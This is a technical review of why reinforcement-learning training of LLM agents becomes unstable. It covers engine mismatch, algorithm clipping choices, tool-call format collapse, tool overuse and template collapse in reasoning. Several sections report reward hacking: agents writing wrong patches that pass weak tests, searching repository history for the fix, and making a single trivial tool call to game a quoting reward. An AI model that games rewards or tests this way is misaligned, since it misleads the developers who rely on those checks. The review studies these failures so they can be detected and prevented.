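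GRPO needs the old probability of each token for its own ratio $\rho$, and developers can get it from either the training engine or the inference engine. In tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the training reward fell with either choice. When the training engine recalculated the old probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped almost to zero after step 1,665. When the inference engine supplied them, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93, and training was also stable with two other random seeds and with a Llama model.

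The two ordinary set-ups fail for different reasons. Recalculating the probabilities in the training engine skews the updates because it treats the tokens as if that engine had sampled them. Taking the probabilities from the inference engine avoids this error, but the update still improves the model as the training engine runs it, and some of the improvement disappears when the inference engine runs the same weights. Early in training on grade-school mathematics, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

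Exact correction with the importance ratio also causes problems, because a few tokens have enormous ratios. This is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a rounding difference can change a token's route. Developers therefore usually cap the ratio. In the VeXact experiments, capping the ratio for each token and discarding responses with too much total mismatch performed almost as well as using matched engines. Yu and colleagues tighten the cap for tokens predicted with high confidence, and their method had the best average score of those they compared on three mixture-of-experts models.

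Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that mismatch results partly from how training proceeds. In their run on mathematics problems, mismatch grew sharply as accuracy collapsed around step 300. Most of the corrections they tried only delayed the collapse, and just one version of the capped ratio prevented it. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth, which makes each update smaller, kept mismatch low. Smaller updates would not have reduced mismatch if it were a fixed amount of rounding noise. Zhang and colleagues suspect that late in training the weights reach a region where the model amplifies rounding errors.

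This result is compatible with the VeXact experiments. Mismatch can distort the updates, which can then move the weights to where the mismatch is larger. Either matching the engines or shrinking the updates would then interrupt the cycle.

All these experiments used mathematics problems with a single answer. Mismatch could be worse for agents because their trajectories are longer. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradient error is at most a constant times the square of the trajectory length, so doubling the length quadruples the limit but not necessarily the error.

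The two programs can also process different text. According to *What Broke & Why*, QwQ-32B's standard chat template, which formats the conversation, caused such a mismatch until its developers patched it. Matching the arithmetic would not fix this kind of error.

### What the choice of algorithm changes

In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared algorithms under similar conditions on agent tasks including ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. They first made training more stable by having a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model imitate successful trajectories, penalizing badly formatted output, and adding a KL penalty. These steps raised GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld by about 21, 7 and 18 percentage points, respectively.

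The algorithms differ mainly in how they limit updates. Under GRPO, once the probability of a token from a failed attempt has fallen by 20%, clipping removes the incentive to lower it further. Two newer algorithms, CISPO and SAPO, keep some of the update beyond the limit. They learned faster than GRPO at first but collapsed around step 130. Their ALFWorld success rates were 54% and 25%, compared with GRPO's 62%. GSPO, which applies the limit to the average change across a whole response, reached 79%.

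During SAPO's collapse, most tokens outside the usual limits came from failed attempts and had already become much less probable. This was only a correlation, so Wang and colleagues tried ignoring such responses in the update, along with two more general remedies. The table gives the success rates on ALFWorld.

| Change | CISPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 25% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 38% | 48% |
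| Larger batch for each update | 22% | 64% |
| Ignoring failed responses that had already lost much probability | 79% | 77% |

The targeted change helped both algorithms far more than the general changes did, which is good evidence that repeatedly lowering the probability of failed attempts causes the collapse under lenient clipping. This mechanism does not explain GRPO's collapse in search agents, because GRPO's clipping already blocks many of these updates.

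GSPO may also not be stable in other settings. When Deng and colleagues used it to train a search agent, training collapsed and the agent scored 0.331. Adding their penalty raised the score to 0.451. The two teams used different tasks and models, and Wang and colleagues prepared theirs more carefully, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

Discarding groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, as *DAPO* does, had mixed effects. Added to GRPO, this filter lowered success on ALFWorld from 62% to 50%. Wang and colleagues explain that early in training, all-failure groups still taught the model the correct format through the penalty for bad formatting. With an algorithm that credits individual steps, the filter raised success on WebShop from 57% to 77% but lowered it on ALFWorld from 81% to 61%.

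Training on old data also hurts performance. If developers sample many attempts before updating the policy, the later updates use attempts from an older version of it. Sampling four times as many groups per round lowered GRPO's success on ALFWorld from 61% to 53%.

### Whether the explanations compete

The VeXact experiments are the strongest test of a cause because they change only the inference engine. The penalty on falling likelihoods and the void-turn filter also prevent collapse, but each changes the updates in several ways. The evidence for other proposed causes is correlational. The overlap between successful and failed searches grew as the probability of correct responses fell, but this does not show how much of the fall the overlap caused. The evidence that unusual tool output starts the drift comes mainly from examining trajectories and comparing single-turn with multi-turn runs.

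The causes can occur together and probably reinforce one another. Unusual tool output and lazy likelihood displacement both make the model produce more low-probability tokens, which mismatch distorts most. Mismatch can also lower the probability of tokens that training should favour, which looks the same as displacement. *RTPO* (2026) treats differences between the text used in sampling and training, poor credit assignment to individual turns, and outdated attempts as linked sources of instability.

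Researchers still disagree about which cause comes first. Deng and colleagues argue that mismatch does not explain why PPO is more stable than GRPO. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) attributes instability in search agents to an imbalance between positive and negative advantages, and other researchers point to low reward variance. Training a search agent on matched engines would show how much displacement remains without the mismatch.

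## How do agents lose the ability to use their tools?

To use a tool well, an agent has to write calls that its harness can parse and decide when a call would help. Training can damage either ability. A coding agent that writes a malformed test call can't run the tests. Another agent may still be able to write a correct call but submit its patch untested because training has made it call tools too rarely. A third may rerun the whole test suite unnecessarily after correcting a comment.

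The success rate alone does not distinguish these faults. Researchers tell them apart by checking whether tool calls parse, counting the calls, changing the required format, and comparing the agent's answers with and without tools.

### When the format breaks

Models use control tokens to mark the start and end of a tool call and the end of their turn. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), Hao, Jin and colleagues describe a structural collapse, in which small models stop placing these tokens correctly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which an agent calls several tools to handle a series of user requests. An attempt earned a reward of 1 only if it left the simulated system in the right state and its calls matched a reference solution.

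Hao and colleagues sort the outputs into four states. In a healthy tool call, the call markers match and the text between them is valid. A healthy response is ordinary text without call markers. Polluted text mixes call markers into ordinary text, for example when a sentence meant for the user ends with a marker that opens a call. In the collapsed state, the model writes almost nothing except control tokens, which results in a void turn.

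Early in training, the Qwen2.5 model kept tool calls separate from ordinary text. Stray markers then began to appear in its replies, and eventually most outputs were an opening marker followed directly by the end of the turn. The reward dropped suddenly, and the KL divergence jumped and stayed high. Hao and colleagues conclude that GRPO had made certain control tokens far too probable. The order of events is consistent with that explanation, but they did not hold those probabilities down to see whether the collapse would stop.

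They also argue that the model keeps its tool-use skill even when its call format breaks. To check this, they tested the Qwen2.5 model on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, once with the call format used in training and once with a different one. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Training | BFCL-V3 | ACEBench, training format | ACEBench, changed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
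| GRPO | 0 | 0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised only | 16.8 | 24.1 | 0 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 17.3 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Interleaved, with correct solutions | 20.0 | 21.6 | 8.8 |
| Interleaved, with solutions and written analyses | 25.8 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

After GRPO, the model scored 0 in its usual format but 24.8 in the changed format, almost as much as before training. It therefore had not forgotten which tool to choose or what arguments to give. However, all of those points came from single-step tasks. On ACEBench's multi-turn tasks, even the untrained model scored 0 in the changed format, so the test can't show whether any multi-turn skill survived. The untrained model also had little multi-turn skill to lose, since it solved only 3.5% of the BFCL tasks.

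Interleaved training alternates blocks of GRPO with supervised training on correct solutions to tasks that the model failed on every attempt. In the best version for Qwen2.5, GPT-5 mini also analyzed the model's attempts and the model learned to reproduce those analyses, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge rather than from a more stable format. Putting this kind of help inside the GRPO groups did not work. The BFCL score was 1.5 when one attempt in eight was a correct solution and 0 when two in eight came with hints.

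The supervised training tied the skill to one way of writing a call, so scores in the changed format fell from 26.0 to 12.0 or lower. With supervised training alone, the model worked in the training format and failed completely in the changed one, which is the opposite of what happened with GRPO. That model's BFCL score is uncertain because the paper's four category scores average 8.0, not 16.8.

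Qwen3-1.7B also gained from interleaving, rising from 12.5 to 23.3 with correct solutions. But it ended at 0 when supervised training came before GRPO. Hao and colleagues attribute this to a formatting mismatch. With reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3's format has an empty reasoning block before each action, which was in the GRPO prompts but missing from the supervised examples.

### Malformed calls that earn rewards

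A model trained in a forgiving harness can also learn to write bad calls. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Arctic-SWE*, a project led by the data company Snowflake, while testing whether coding agents could memorize a small set of tasks. Developers routinely check supervised training this way, because a program that can't fit a few examples probably has a bug. The researchers chose 160 software tasks that Qwen3.5-4B had solved at least once in four attempts and trained on them for many epochs (passes through the set).

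Two public training recipes adapted to this model both reached a reward of about 70%. The Prime-RL recipe, which samples new attempts while the model is still updating, collapsed by epoch 11 and did not recover. With the SkyRL recipe, which waits for each update to finish, reward fell to 36.2% as the share of attempts that submitted a solution dropped from 96% to 61%, but it recovered within two updates.

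Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to how harnesses handle mistakes. When the model writes a malformed call, many harnesses return a hint and let it retry the call. If the attempt at the task then succeeds, the update reinforces the malformed call too. They therefore ended an attempt with zero reward as soon as the model formatted a turn badly, repeated a call or exhausted its budget. Training performance rose to 74.5% but began to collapse at epoch 42, again with format problems.

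The remaining errors got through because the check examined each call after parsing, and parsers repair many mistakes. Liu and colleagues wrote 13 malformed turns and ran them through four public training frameworks. Prime-RL executed a call for 8 of them, slime and miles for 10 each, and SkyRL for 7 of the 10 that applied to its format. Some repairs changed what the call did. When a call that should have listed files also contained a second command, the parsers for that format kept only the last command, so the call deleted a folder.

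The researchers' own check had let 6 of the 13 through. After they added a check on the raw tokens, training no longer collapsed, and the reward held at around 80%. It rose to about 96% after they also reduced the numerical mismatch between the two engines, rebuilt cached calculations after each update, and spread the work so that fewer attempts went out of date. With these system changes but without the raw-token check, reruns of the Prime-RL recipe and the first format check still collapsed. Most of these comparisons used a single run, so the size of the gains is less certain than the order in which the problems appeared.

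Repaired calls may also have contributed to the stray markers in Hao and colleagues' models, but only if their harness let malformed calls through.

Agents can forget how to do tasks they have mastered, even with a strict format check. On a larger set of 7,500 tasks, Liu and colleagues retired each task from training once all eight attempts at it succeeded. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified peaked at 64.2% at step 250 and fell to 55.6% over the next 200 steps. Its average reward on the retired tasks fell from 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. The training reward hardly changed, because retired tasks still counted as solved. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same tasks with the same settings stayed at 0.97. The researchers suspect that the smaller model lacks the capacity to keep old tasks while learning new ones.

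### Correct calls, wrong patches

An agent can also make flawless tool calls and earn a reward for a patch that doesn't fix the bug. Liu and colleagues audited 17,861 software tasks that had passed the standard validation, which only checks that the tests fail before the reference fix and pass after it. They gave a model the tests and the reference fix and had it try to write a wrong patch that passed the tests and was a plausible response to the issue. It succeeded on 5,351 tasks, or 30%. In an example from Snowflake, an issue asks for a class called EnumMeta to be renamed EnumType. The tests check only that the new name can be imported, so a one-line alias for the old name passes all 20.

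An agent in training may not find the wrong patches that pass the original tests. To check, Liu and colleagues trained on 4,889 of these tasks twice, once with the original tests and once with tests they had strengthened, and kept everything else the same. With the stronger tests, the agent scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, more than the other run reached in 350. The share of training tasks it solved on every attempt was lower, 29.0% against 40.9% by step 250, which suggests that many of the successes under the original tests were false. In Zhang's experiment on short Python problems, weak tests did almost no harm. The results could differ because Liu and colleagues used longer tasks and a larger model, or because their original tests missed a different kind of error.

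Tools also give an agent new ways to get the answer without solving the problem. In one run, the researchers left in place each repository's full version history, which contained the fix. Snowflake reports that the share of attempts that searched this history rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 steps.

### When the reward pays for calls

If an outcome reward does not protect tool use, a developer might reward the tool calls themselves. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, tried several such rewards with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agent answers questions by searching Freebase, a database that stores facts as entities and the relations between them. The agent's four commands list an entity's incoming or outgoing relations or follow one of them to other entities. Most entities appear as codes, and a failed search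 returns an empty list.

The researchers compared seven designs, some of which also changed the KL penalty or the model's starting point. Each score is the share of 3,531 test questions that the model answered exactly correctly.

| What the reward counts | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only (two versions) | 0%, with no validly formatted responses |
| Also valid, relevant calls that match the reasoning | 32.5%, with one call per question whose result the answer almost never used |
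| Answers, variety of commands, and non-empty results | 32.2% at step 100, then near 0% by step 250 |
| The same, with a KL penalty five times as strong | 38.4%, stable to at least step 400 |
| Answers, variety of commands, and results quoted in the answer | 39.5% at step 250, then 0% at step 300 |
| Variety and non-empty results, after imitating its own successes | 40.0%, stable |

An agent rewarded only for correct answers never learned the format of tool calls. When the reward also covered the format, the agent made exactly one call per question, always with the one command that never returns an empty list, and then answered from memory. Only one answer in the test set was correct and contained something the tool had returned. Sun and Kazakov confirmed that the calls were useless by giving the agent 16 attempts at each of 500 questions. It solved no more of them with tools than without,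 while the agent rewarded for varied commands solved 14 percentage points more.

That agent then began writing its search calls inside its reasoning text, where the harness could not parse them, and by step 250 it was repeating itself. A stronger penalty for diverging from the original model delayed this failure, but the benefit did not rise steadily with the penalty at intermediate strengths.

The fourth failure, which gives the paper its title, came from rewarding calls whose results appear in the answer. At first, the share of questions the agent answered correctly using a tool's output rose, from 3.8% to 9.6% over 250 steps, while it made a steady three calls per question. Within the next 50 steps, calls fell from 3.0 to 1.0 per question and exactly correct answers disappeared. Training with four random seeds gave the same pattern, with a peak at step 200 or 250 and no exactly correct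 answers by step 300. Some badly formed answers still contained the correct one, but the share of responses containing it fell from 46.1% to 12.1%.

The likely cause is in how the reward counted calls. One part of it was

$$r = \frac{\text{calls that returned something quoted in the answer}}{\text{all calls}}$$

An agent gets 1/3 if it makes three tool calls and quotes a result from one of them, but 1 if it makes a single call, copies any name from the result and stops. The total reward was highest at step 300, when the agent got nothing exactly right, so the failure began as reward hacking. By step 400 the reward had collapsed too.

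Sun and Kazakov relate the failures to four features of the interface, which they call channels. First, the agent can't tell from an empty list whether the entity or the relation was wrong, whereas a Python error identifies the failing line. Second, the codes and relation names mean little to a language model. Third, the agent has to copy the codes exactly from one turn to the next. Fourth, the model probably saw few searches of this kind in its original training. They offer the channels as a way to organize the results, not as proven causes.

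Their follow-up experiments point more toward the reward. The collapse still happened in both runs that replaced the empty lists with messages explaining each failure, though the messages may also have given the agent more text to quote. Requiring two different successful calls before the quoting reward applied prevented the collapse in all three runs, which lasted 300 to 400 steps. The interface may better explain why scores stayed low throughout. GPT-4o, without training on this task, wrote valid calls almost every time, but its responses contained the right answer for only 6.2% of 500 questions.

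In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B used a tool on 44% of questions before GRPO and on almost none after 50 steps, although the recipe rewarded tool calls. By step 100 its accuracy had risen from 28.4% to 34.5%, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the loss of tool use. The recipe differed from the one that produced the sudden collapse in Qwen, so the two results do not show that the model families fail differently.

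### Needless calls and missing calls

The opposite fault is calling a tool when the model could have answered without it. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on grade-school mathematics problems. It classed a problem as easy for a model if the model solved it without tools in at least half of eight attempts. It then gave the models optional access to tools.

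| Models | Calls per easy problem | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained with RLVR to use tools | 1.42 | 93.2% | 89.9% |
| Six open general models | 0.86 | 95.8% | 81.3% |
| Six frontier models | 0.53 | 93.2% | 86.4% |

The models trained with RLVR called tools most often but lost the least accuracy by doing so. This is weak evidence that training caused the extra calls, because the models differ in many other ways and the four RLVR models ranged from 0.21 to 3.09 calls per problem. Part of the fall in accuracy may also be a statistical effect, because the same attempts seem to have been used both to select the easy problems and to measure baseline accuracy on them, and scores chosen for being high tend to be lower on a second test.

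Experiments that change the reward give better evidence. Zeng and colleagues report that tool calls increased during training when only correct answers earned a reward. When they also rewarded efficient tool use, calls fell by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. An outcome reward is the same for a correct answer whether the model made five calls or none, so it doesn't discourage unnecessary calls when calling tools sometimes helps.

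The same model can call tools too often on some problems and too rarely on others. Zeng and colleagues estimated how well each model could solve a problem without tools by sampling 1,024 answers. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools, yet it often made no call on problems it solved less than 20% of the time. Neither the average number of calls nor a check of their syntax would show this. The researchers attribute the pattern to the model misjudging what it knows. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to prefer correct answers with fewer calls cut its tool use by 82.8% and raised accuracy by 3%.

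A flat charge for every call can replace overuse with underuse. On a hard question, the few successful attempts may be the ones that used tools, and the charge lowers their reward. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, also point out that GRPO often has nothing to compare, because almost every attempt in a group uses a tool. Their method forbids tools in at least two of 16 attempts. It then multiplies the reward of each attempt by

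$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(c-c_{\min})}$$

where $d$ is the share of attempts that failed, $c$ is the number of calls in this attempt, $c_{\min}$ is the fewest calls in any successful attempt, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Attempts without tools are exempt. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and a successful attempt makes two more calls than necessary. If 12 of the 16 attempts succeed, it keeps 53% of its reward. If only two succeed, it keeps 92%.

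On four sets of questions that require looking up facts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way made 2.08 tool calls per question, against 2.87 under GRPO, and its answers overlapped more with the correct ones, scoring 51.6 against 46.8. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5%, but the number of calls did not fall. The method also gives extra weight to some tokens according to the model's confidence, so the better scores do not come only from choosing calls more carefully. On the grade-school problems, the trained agent still made about one call per problem and got 92.0% right, compared with 90.2% for the same model before training and without tools.

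## When does an agent's reasoning stop depending on the task?

Most agents write reasoning before each action. The verifier usually checks only the outcome, so an agent can earn the full reward with reasoning that has little to do with its situation. A coding agent might begin every repair, whatever the bug, by writing that it will inspect the relevant file and make a minimal change. If it then fixes the bug, the training update makes that sentence more likely next time.

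Researchers have described two versions of this problem. In the Echo Trap, an agent settles into repeating a few reasoning patterns. In template collapse, the wording keeps varying but no longer depends on the task. Template collapse is harder to detect because policy entropy, the usual measure of variety, can stay high.

### The Echo Trap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) named the Echo Trap in *RAGEN* after training small Qwen2.5 models on four tasks. In Bandit, the model chooses once between two professions, such as teacher and engineer, one of which has a riskier but potentially higher payoff. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets in a grid and cannot pull them. In Frozen Lake, it has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. The fourth task, WebShop, is a simulated shop. The researchers used a 3-billion-parameter model for WebShop and a 0.5-billion-parameter model for the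 others, and allowed at most five turns per attempt.

With both PPO and GRPO, performance on Bandit and Sokoban improved at first and then collapsed. WebShop training succeeded, probably because the model already earned high rewards at the start. In Bandit, the model initially reasoned in various ways about what the professions implied about the payoffs, but later repeated fixed phrases. The researchers suspect that training amplified shortcuts the model already had. A phrase that earns a reward becomes more likely, so it appears in more of the attempts the model trains on and earns more rewards. They present this as a problem of multi-turn training, although Bandit has only one turn.

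The table gives the results of a search for warning signs: when the spread of rewards fell, what happened to the average reward, and when the gradients spiked.

| Task | Reward spread (PPO) | Average reward (PPO) | Gradients spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | drops at step 40 | collapses at step 90 | step 90 |
| Bandit | lowest around step 70 | peaks at step 120 | step 170 |
| Sokoban | collapses near step 10 | collapses near step 10 | step 110 |

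The reward spread gave an early warning in Frozen Lake and Bandit but not in Sokoban. A drop in spread is also ambiguous, because identical successes have as little spread as identical failures. The Frozen Lake agent was performing almost perfectly when its spread dropped. The gradient spikes came too late to be useful, since the models seldom recovered afterwards.

Entropy was even harder to interpret. The paper's introduction lists falling entropy as a sign of the Echo Trap, but its results describe a steady fall as healthy and associate collapse with sudden rises or erratic changes. *ECHO* (2026) reports a healthy fall. Its agents ask questions to narrow down a set of candidates, and their entropy fell during training while the variety of their questions stayed close to the maximum. They resolved 66.1% of episodes, compared with 17.1% for agents trained with GRPO.

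Researchers use the name "Echo Trap" in different ways. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that search and write reports, follows the original meaning and describes it as a rapid loss of variety in the policy. *EvoTrainer* (2026) applies the term to attempts at software tasks that run past 60 turns and earn nothing for correctness. In one run, the average attempt grew from about 36 turns to 76, and the number of attempts caught by a filter for degenerate behavior rose from 23 to 194, while the validation score rose from 29.7% to 33.3%. These long failures differ from the Bandit agent's stock phrases, which spread because they earned rewards.

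### Variety within a prompt and between prompts

A year later, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) explained how reasoning can stop depending on the task while entropy stays high. The two papers share several authors.

Let $X$, "the prompt", be everything in the agent's context before it reasons at a given turn, and let $Z$ be the reasoning it then writes.

 The entropy $H(Z)$ measures how uncertain the reasoning is to someone who does not know the prompt. The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid X)$ measures the uncertainty that remains once they do. The difference is what the prompt reveals about the reasoning, known as the mutual information $I(X;Z)$, so

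$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The formal definition gives the same result. Mutual information is the average logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the reasoning given its own prompt divided by its average probability over all prompts. Splitting the logarithm into a difference and averaging each part gives $H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$.

Suppose there are two equally likely prompts and four styles of reasoning. One agent uses all four styles equally often on both prompts. Another uses two of the styles on one prompt and the remaining two on the other.

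| Agent | $H(Z \mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ | $H(Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four styles on both prompts | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Two separate styles for each prompt | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Choosing equally among four styles gives 2 bits of entropy, and choosing equally between two gives 1 bit. Both agents use each style a quarter of the time overall, so their total variety is the same. Policy entropy corresponds to $H(Z \mid X)$, which is higher for the agent that ignores its prompt, so a developer who treated high entropy as healthy would prefer the wrong agent.

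Wang and colleagues use the two quantities to define four regimes:

| | Reasoning depends on the prompt | Reasoning does not depend on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Varied for a given prompt | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| Nearly fixed for a given prompt | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

The repetitive Bandit responses look like low-entropy collapse, but the RAGEN experiments did not measure whether they still depended on the prompt.

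Developers often try to remedy low entropy by adding an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favours more varied output. The formula also shows that this can reduce mutual information. If the bonus raises $H(Z \mid X)$ by 0.5 bits but total variety by only 0.2 bits, mutual information falls by 0.3 bits.

### Matching reasoning to its prompt

Wang and colleagues estimate the mutual information by cross-scoring, because there are too many possible texts to calculate it exactly. They take a batch of $P$ prompts, sample reasoning several times for each, and calculate the model's probability of producing each sample after every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning is specific to its prompt, it should be most probable after that prompt.

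The simplest score, retrieval accuracy, is the share of samples for which this is true. If the reasoning is unrelated to the prompts, the score falls to the chance level, which is $1/P$ for $P$ prompts. That is 1.6% for 64 prompts, but 12.5% for the eight prompts per batch in most of the experiments.

A second score takes the average log-probability per token after the sample's own prompt and subtracts the corresponding figure for an equal mixture of all the prompts. It is zero if the prompt makes no difference. For monitoring, the researchers rescale the score and smooth it over training steps.

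Either score can serve as a gauge, a quantity that developers log during training to detect a failure. When prompts were not filtered during training, retrieval accuracy declined well before the success rate did, while entropy remained high. Format checks would not have caught the problem, since some runs had almost perfectly formatted output but low mutual information.

The gauge measures only whether the reasoning reflects the prompt. An agent that copied its prompt into its reasoning would score well without having worked anything out.

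### Why similar rewards might cause it

Wang and colleagues trace template collapse to prompts on which all attempts earn similar rewards. Each update combines the task gradient, which is computed from the advantages, with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus that do not depend on the rewards.

If the advantage is the reward minus the average for the prompt, similar rewards give advantages close to zero. The researchers prove that for a prompt $x$

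$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le C\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R \mid x)}$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(R \mid x)$ is the reward variance and $C$ reflects how sensitive the attempts' probabilities are to the weights. Reducing the variance a hundredfold lowers this limit tenfold. The KL and entropy terms keep their full strength, so they make up more of the update. Neither favours reasoning that fits the prompt, and the entropy bonus keeps the wording varied. Over many updates, the agent could drift toward varied but generic reasoning.

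To check this, the researchers sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the gradients. The task gradient grew with the variance, while the combined KL and entropy gradient stayed about the same. The paper is inconsistent about the task gradient in the group with the least variance, describing it as almost zero in the text but as substantial and almost useless in a figure caption.

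The explanation needs adjusting for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and so can keep the task gradient strong even when the rewards barely differ. The paper shows that this division also magnifies random differences in reward, so the problem under GRPO would be a noisy signal.

It is also doubtful that the KL penalty erases the reasoning's dependence on the prompt. The penalty pulls the model toward a reference model whose reasoning may depend heavily on the prompt, and the researchers prove that a model close enough to the reference keeps similar mutual information. In one of their comparisons, the measure stayed stable in runs with KL or entropy regularization and fell sharply in the baseline run, which is hard to reconcile with either term erasing the dependence.

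A more direct experiment used Sokoban and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. At each step, the researchers ranked the prompts by reward variance and divided them into quarters. They trained four models, each on a different quarter.

| Prompts used for training | Success | Mutual-information gauge | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
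| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The gauge fell steadily from the top quarter to the bottom. Success fell a little less steadily than the paper claims, because the lowest quarter did slightly better than the third. Entropy showed no consistent pattern.

This is good evidence that prompts with varied rewards teach the model more. It is weaker evidence that the KL and entropy terms make the reasoning depend less on the task, because all four models were trained with the same regularization. Repeating the experiment without those terms would show whether they cause the problem or whether the models learned too little from uninformative prompts.

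### Training on the prompts with varied rewards

The proposed remedy filters the prompts before each update. It ranks them by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked prompts until they account for a set share of the total variance, usually 90%. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the total is 10, and the filter keeps only the first two, which add up to 9. *DAPO*'s filter would discard only the two prompts with zero variance.

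The earlier RAGEN experiments used a simpler version, which kept a fixed share of prompts. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the prompts delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it, though GRPO benefited less.

Wang and colleagues tested the newer filter on Sokoban, Frozen Lake, MetaMathQA mathematics questions, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows how filtering changed the peak success rate, in percentage points.

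| Training set-up | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Qwen2.5 3B | +16.0 | +10.9 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| DAPO, same model | +5.1 | +2.1 | +2.8 | +1.6 |
| GRPO, same model | +9.0 | −3.0 | +1.2 | +2.2 |
| Dr. GRPO, same model | −0.4 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| PPO, Qwen2.5 0.5B | +22.9 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| PPO, Qwen2.5 1.5B | +6.2 | +1.6 | +7.0 | +1.6 |
| PPO, Qwen2.5 7B | +4.9 | −0.6 | +11.7 | +0.3 |
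| PPO, Qwen2.5 3B, instruction-tuned | +14.2 | +2.3 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| PPO, Llama 3.2 3B | +18.8 | −0.2 | +3.7 | −1.2 |

Dr. GRPO is a variant that changes how GRPO normalizes its updates. Filtering raised scores by an average of 10.7 points on Sokoban, 3.2 on MetaMathQA, 1.5 on Frozen Lake and 0.5 on Countdown, where most models already scored above 95%. A vision-language model improved far more on Frozen Lake, from 19.5% to 79.0%, when it saw the grid as an image. Including that model's four results, filtering raised the score in 30 of 40 cases, lowered it in eight and left it unchanged in two. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since each score comes from 512 test prompts. The paper gives GRPO's average gain as 3.7 points, but the four GRPO figures average 2.35.

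Even on Sokoban, the size of the benefit is uncertain. In the paper's experiments with the 3-billion-parameter model, filtering raised success from 12.9% to 28.9%, from 15.6% to 23.6%, or from 17% to 38%, depending on the experiment. Filtering also shortened each training step by 26% to 41%, because the program calculated gradients for fewer attempts.

Filtering by reward variance works only if the variance reflects the agent's decisions. In tests on Frozen Lake, making the ice more slippery gave more of the agent's moves random results. The filter had a clear advantage when up to half of the moves were random. The advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%, because luck produced much of the difference between attempts and high variance no longer identified useful prompts.

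The filter also needs prompts that differ in their reward variance. In one GRPO run on Frozen Lake, the variances were fairly similar, and filtering lowered success by 5 points because it discarded useful data. The researchers propose calculating the ratio of the variances' standard deviation to their mean before training. This ratio was 0.33 in the Frozen Lake run and above 1.1 in two Sokoban runs that benefited from filtering, but three runs are too few to establish a threshold.

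### How well the gauge tracks success

Wang and colleagues measured how each gauge correlated with success across runs with different KL penalties, entropy bonuses and filter settings. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the runs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was +0.39 for the best version of the mutual-information gauge and between −0.11 and −0.14 for the entropy measures.

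Mutual information was therefore the better guide to success, but its correlation of +0.39 is modest, and it is the highest among several versions of the measure. The filter settings may also explain part of the correlation. Filtering on reward variance tends to raise both success and mutual information, so the two would be correlated across these runs even if one did not cause the other.

Success and the gauge can diverge widely in individual runs. When training kept every Sokoban prompt but used only each prompt's eight best and eight worst attempts, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% while the gauge fell from 0.83 to 0.20. A run filtered by response length reached 91% retrieval accuracy at its best checkpoint, the highest in that set of experiments, but its success peaked at only 16% and training later collapsed. The run with the highest success rate in the set, 45%, had a retrieval accuracy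 of 36%, compared with 54% for the unfiltered run.

Most of these experiments used models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on short tasks. Sokoban and Frozen Lake allowed at most five turns and ten moves. A software agent's context changes much more over a hundred turns, and a file name alone could be enough to match its reasoning to the right prompt. A high score for such an agent might therefore be even weaker evidence of good reasoning.

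The researchers also treat shorter reasoning as a sign of template collapse, because reasoning got shorter during training in all eight settings they examined. But it got shorter in both a filtered and an unfiltered Sokoban run, so length does not distinguish the healthy run from the unhealthy one.

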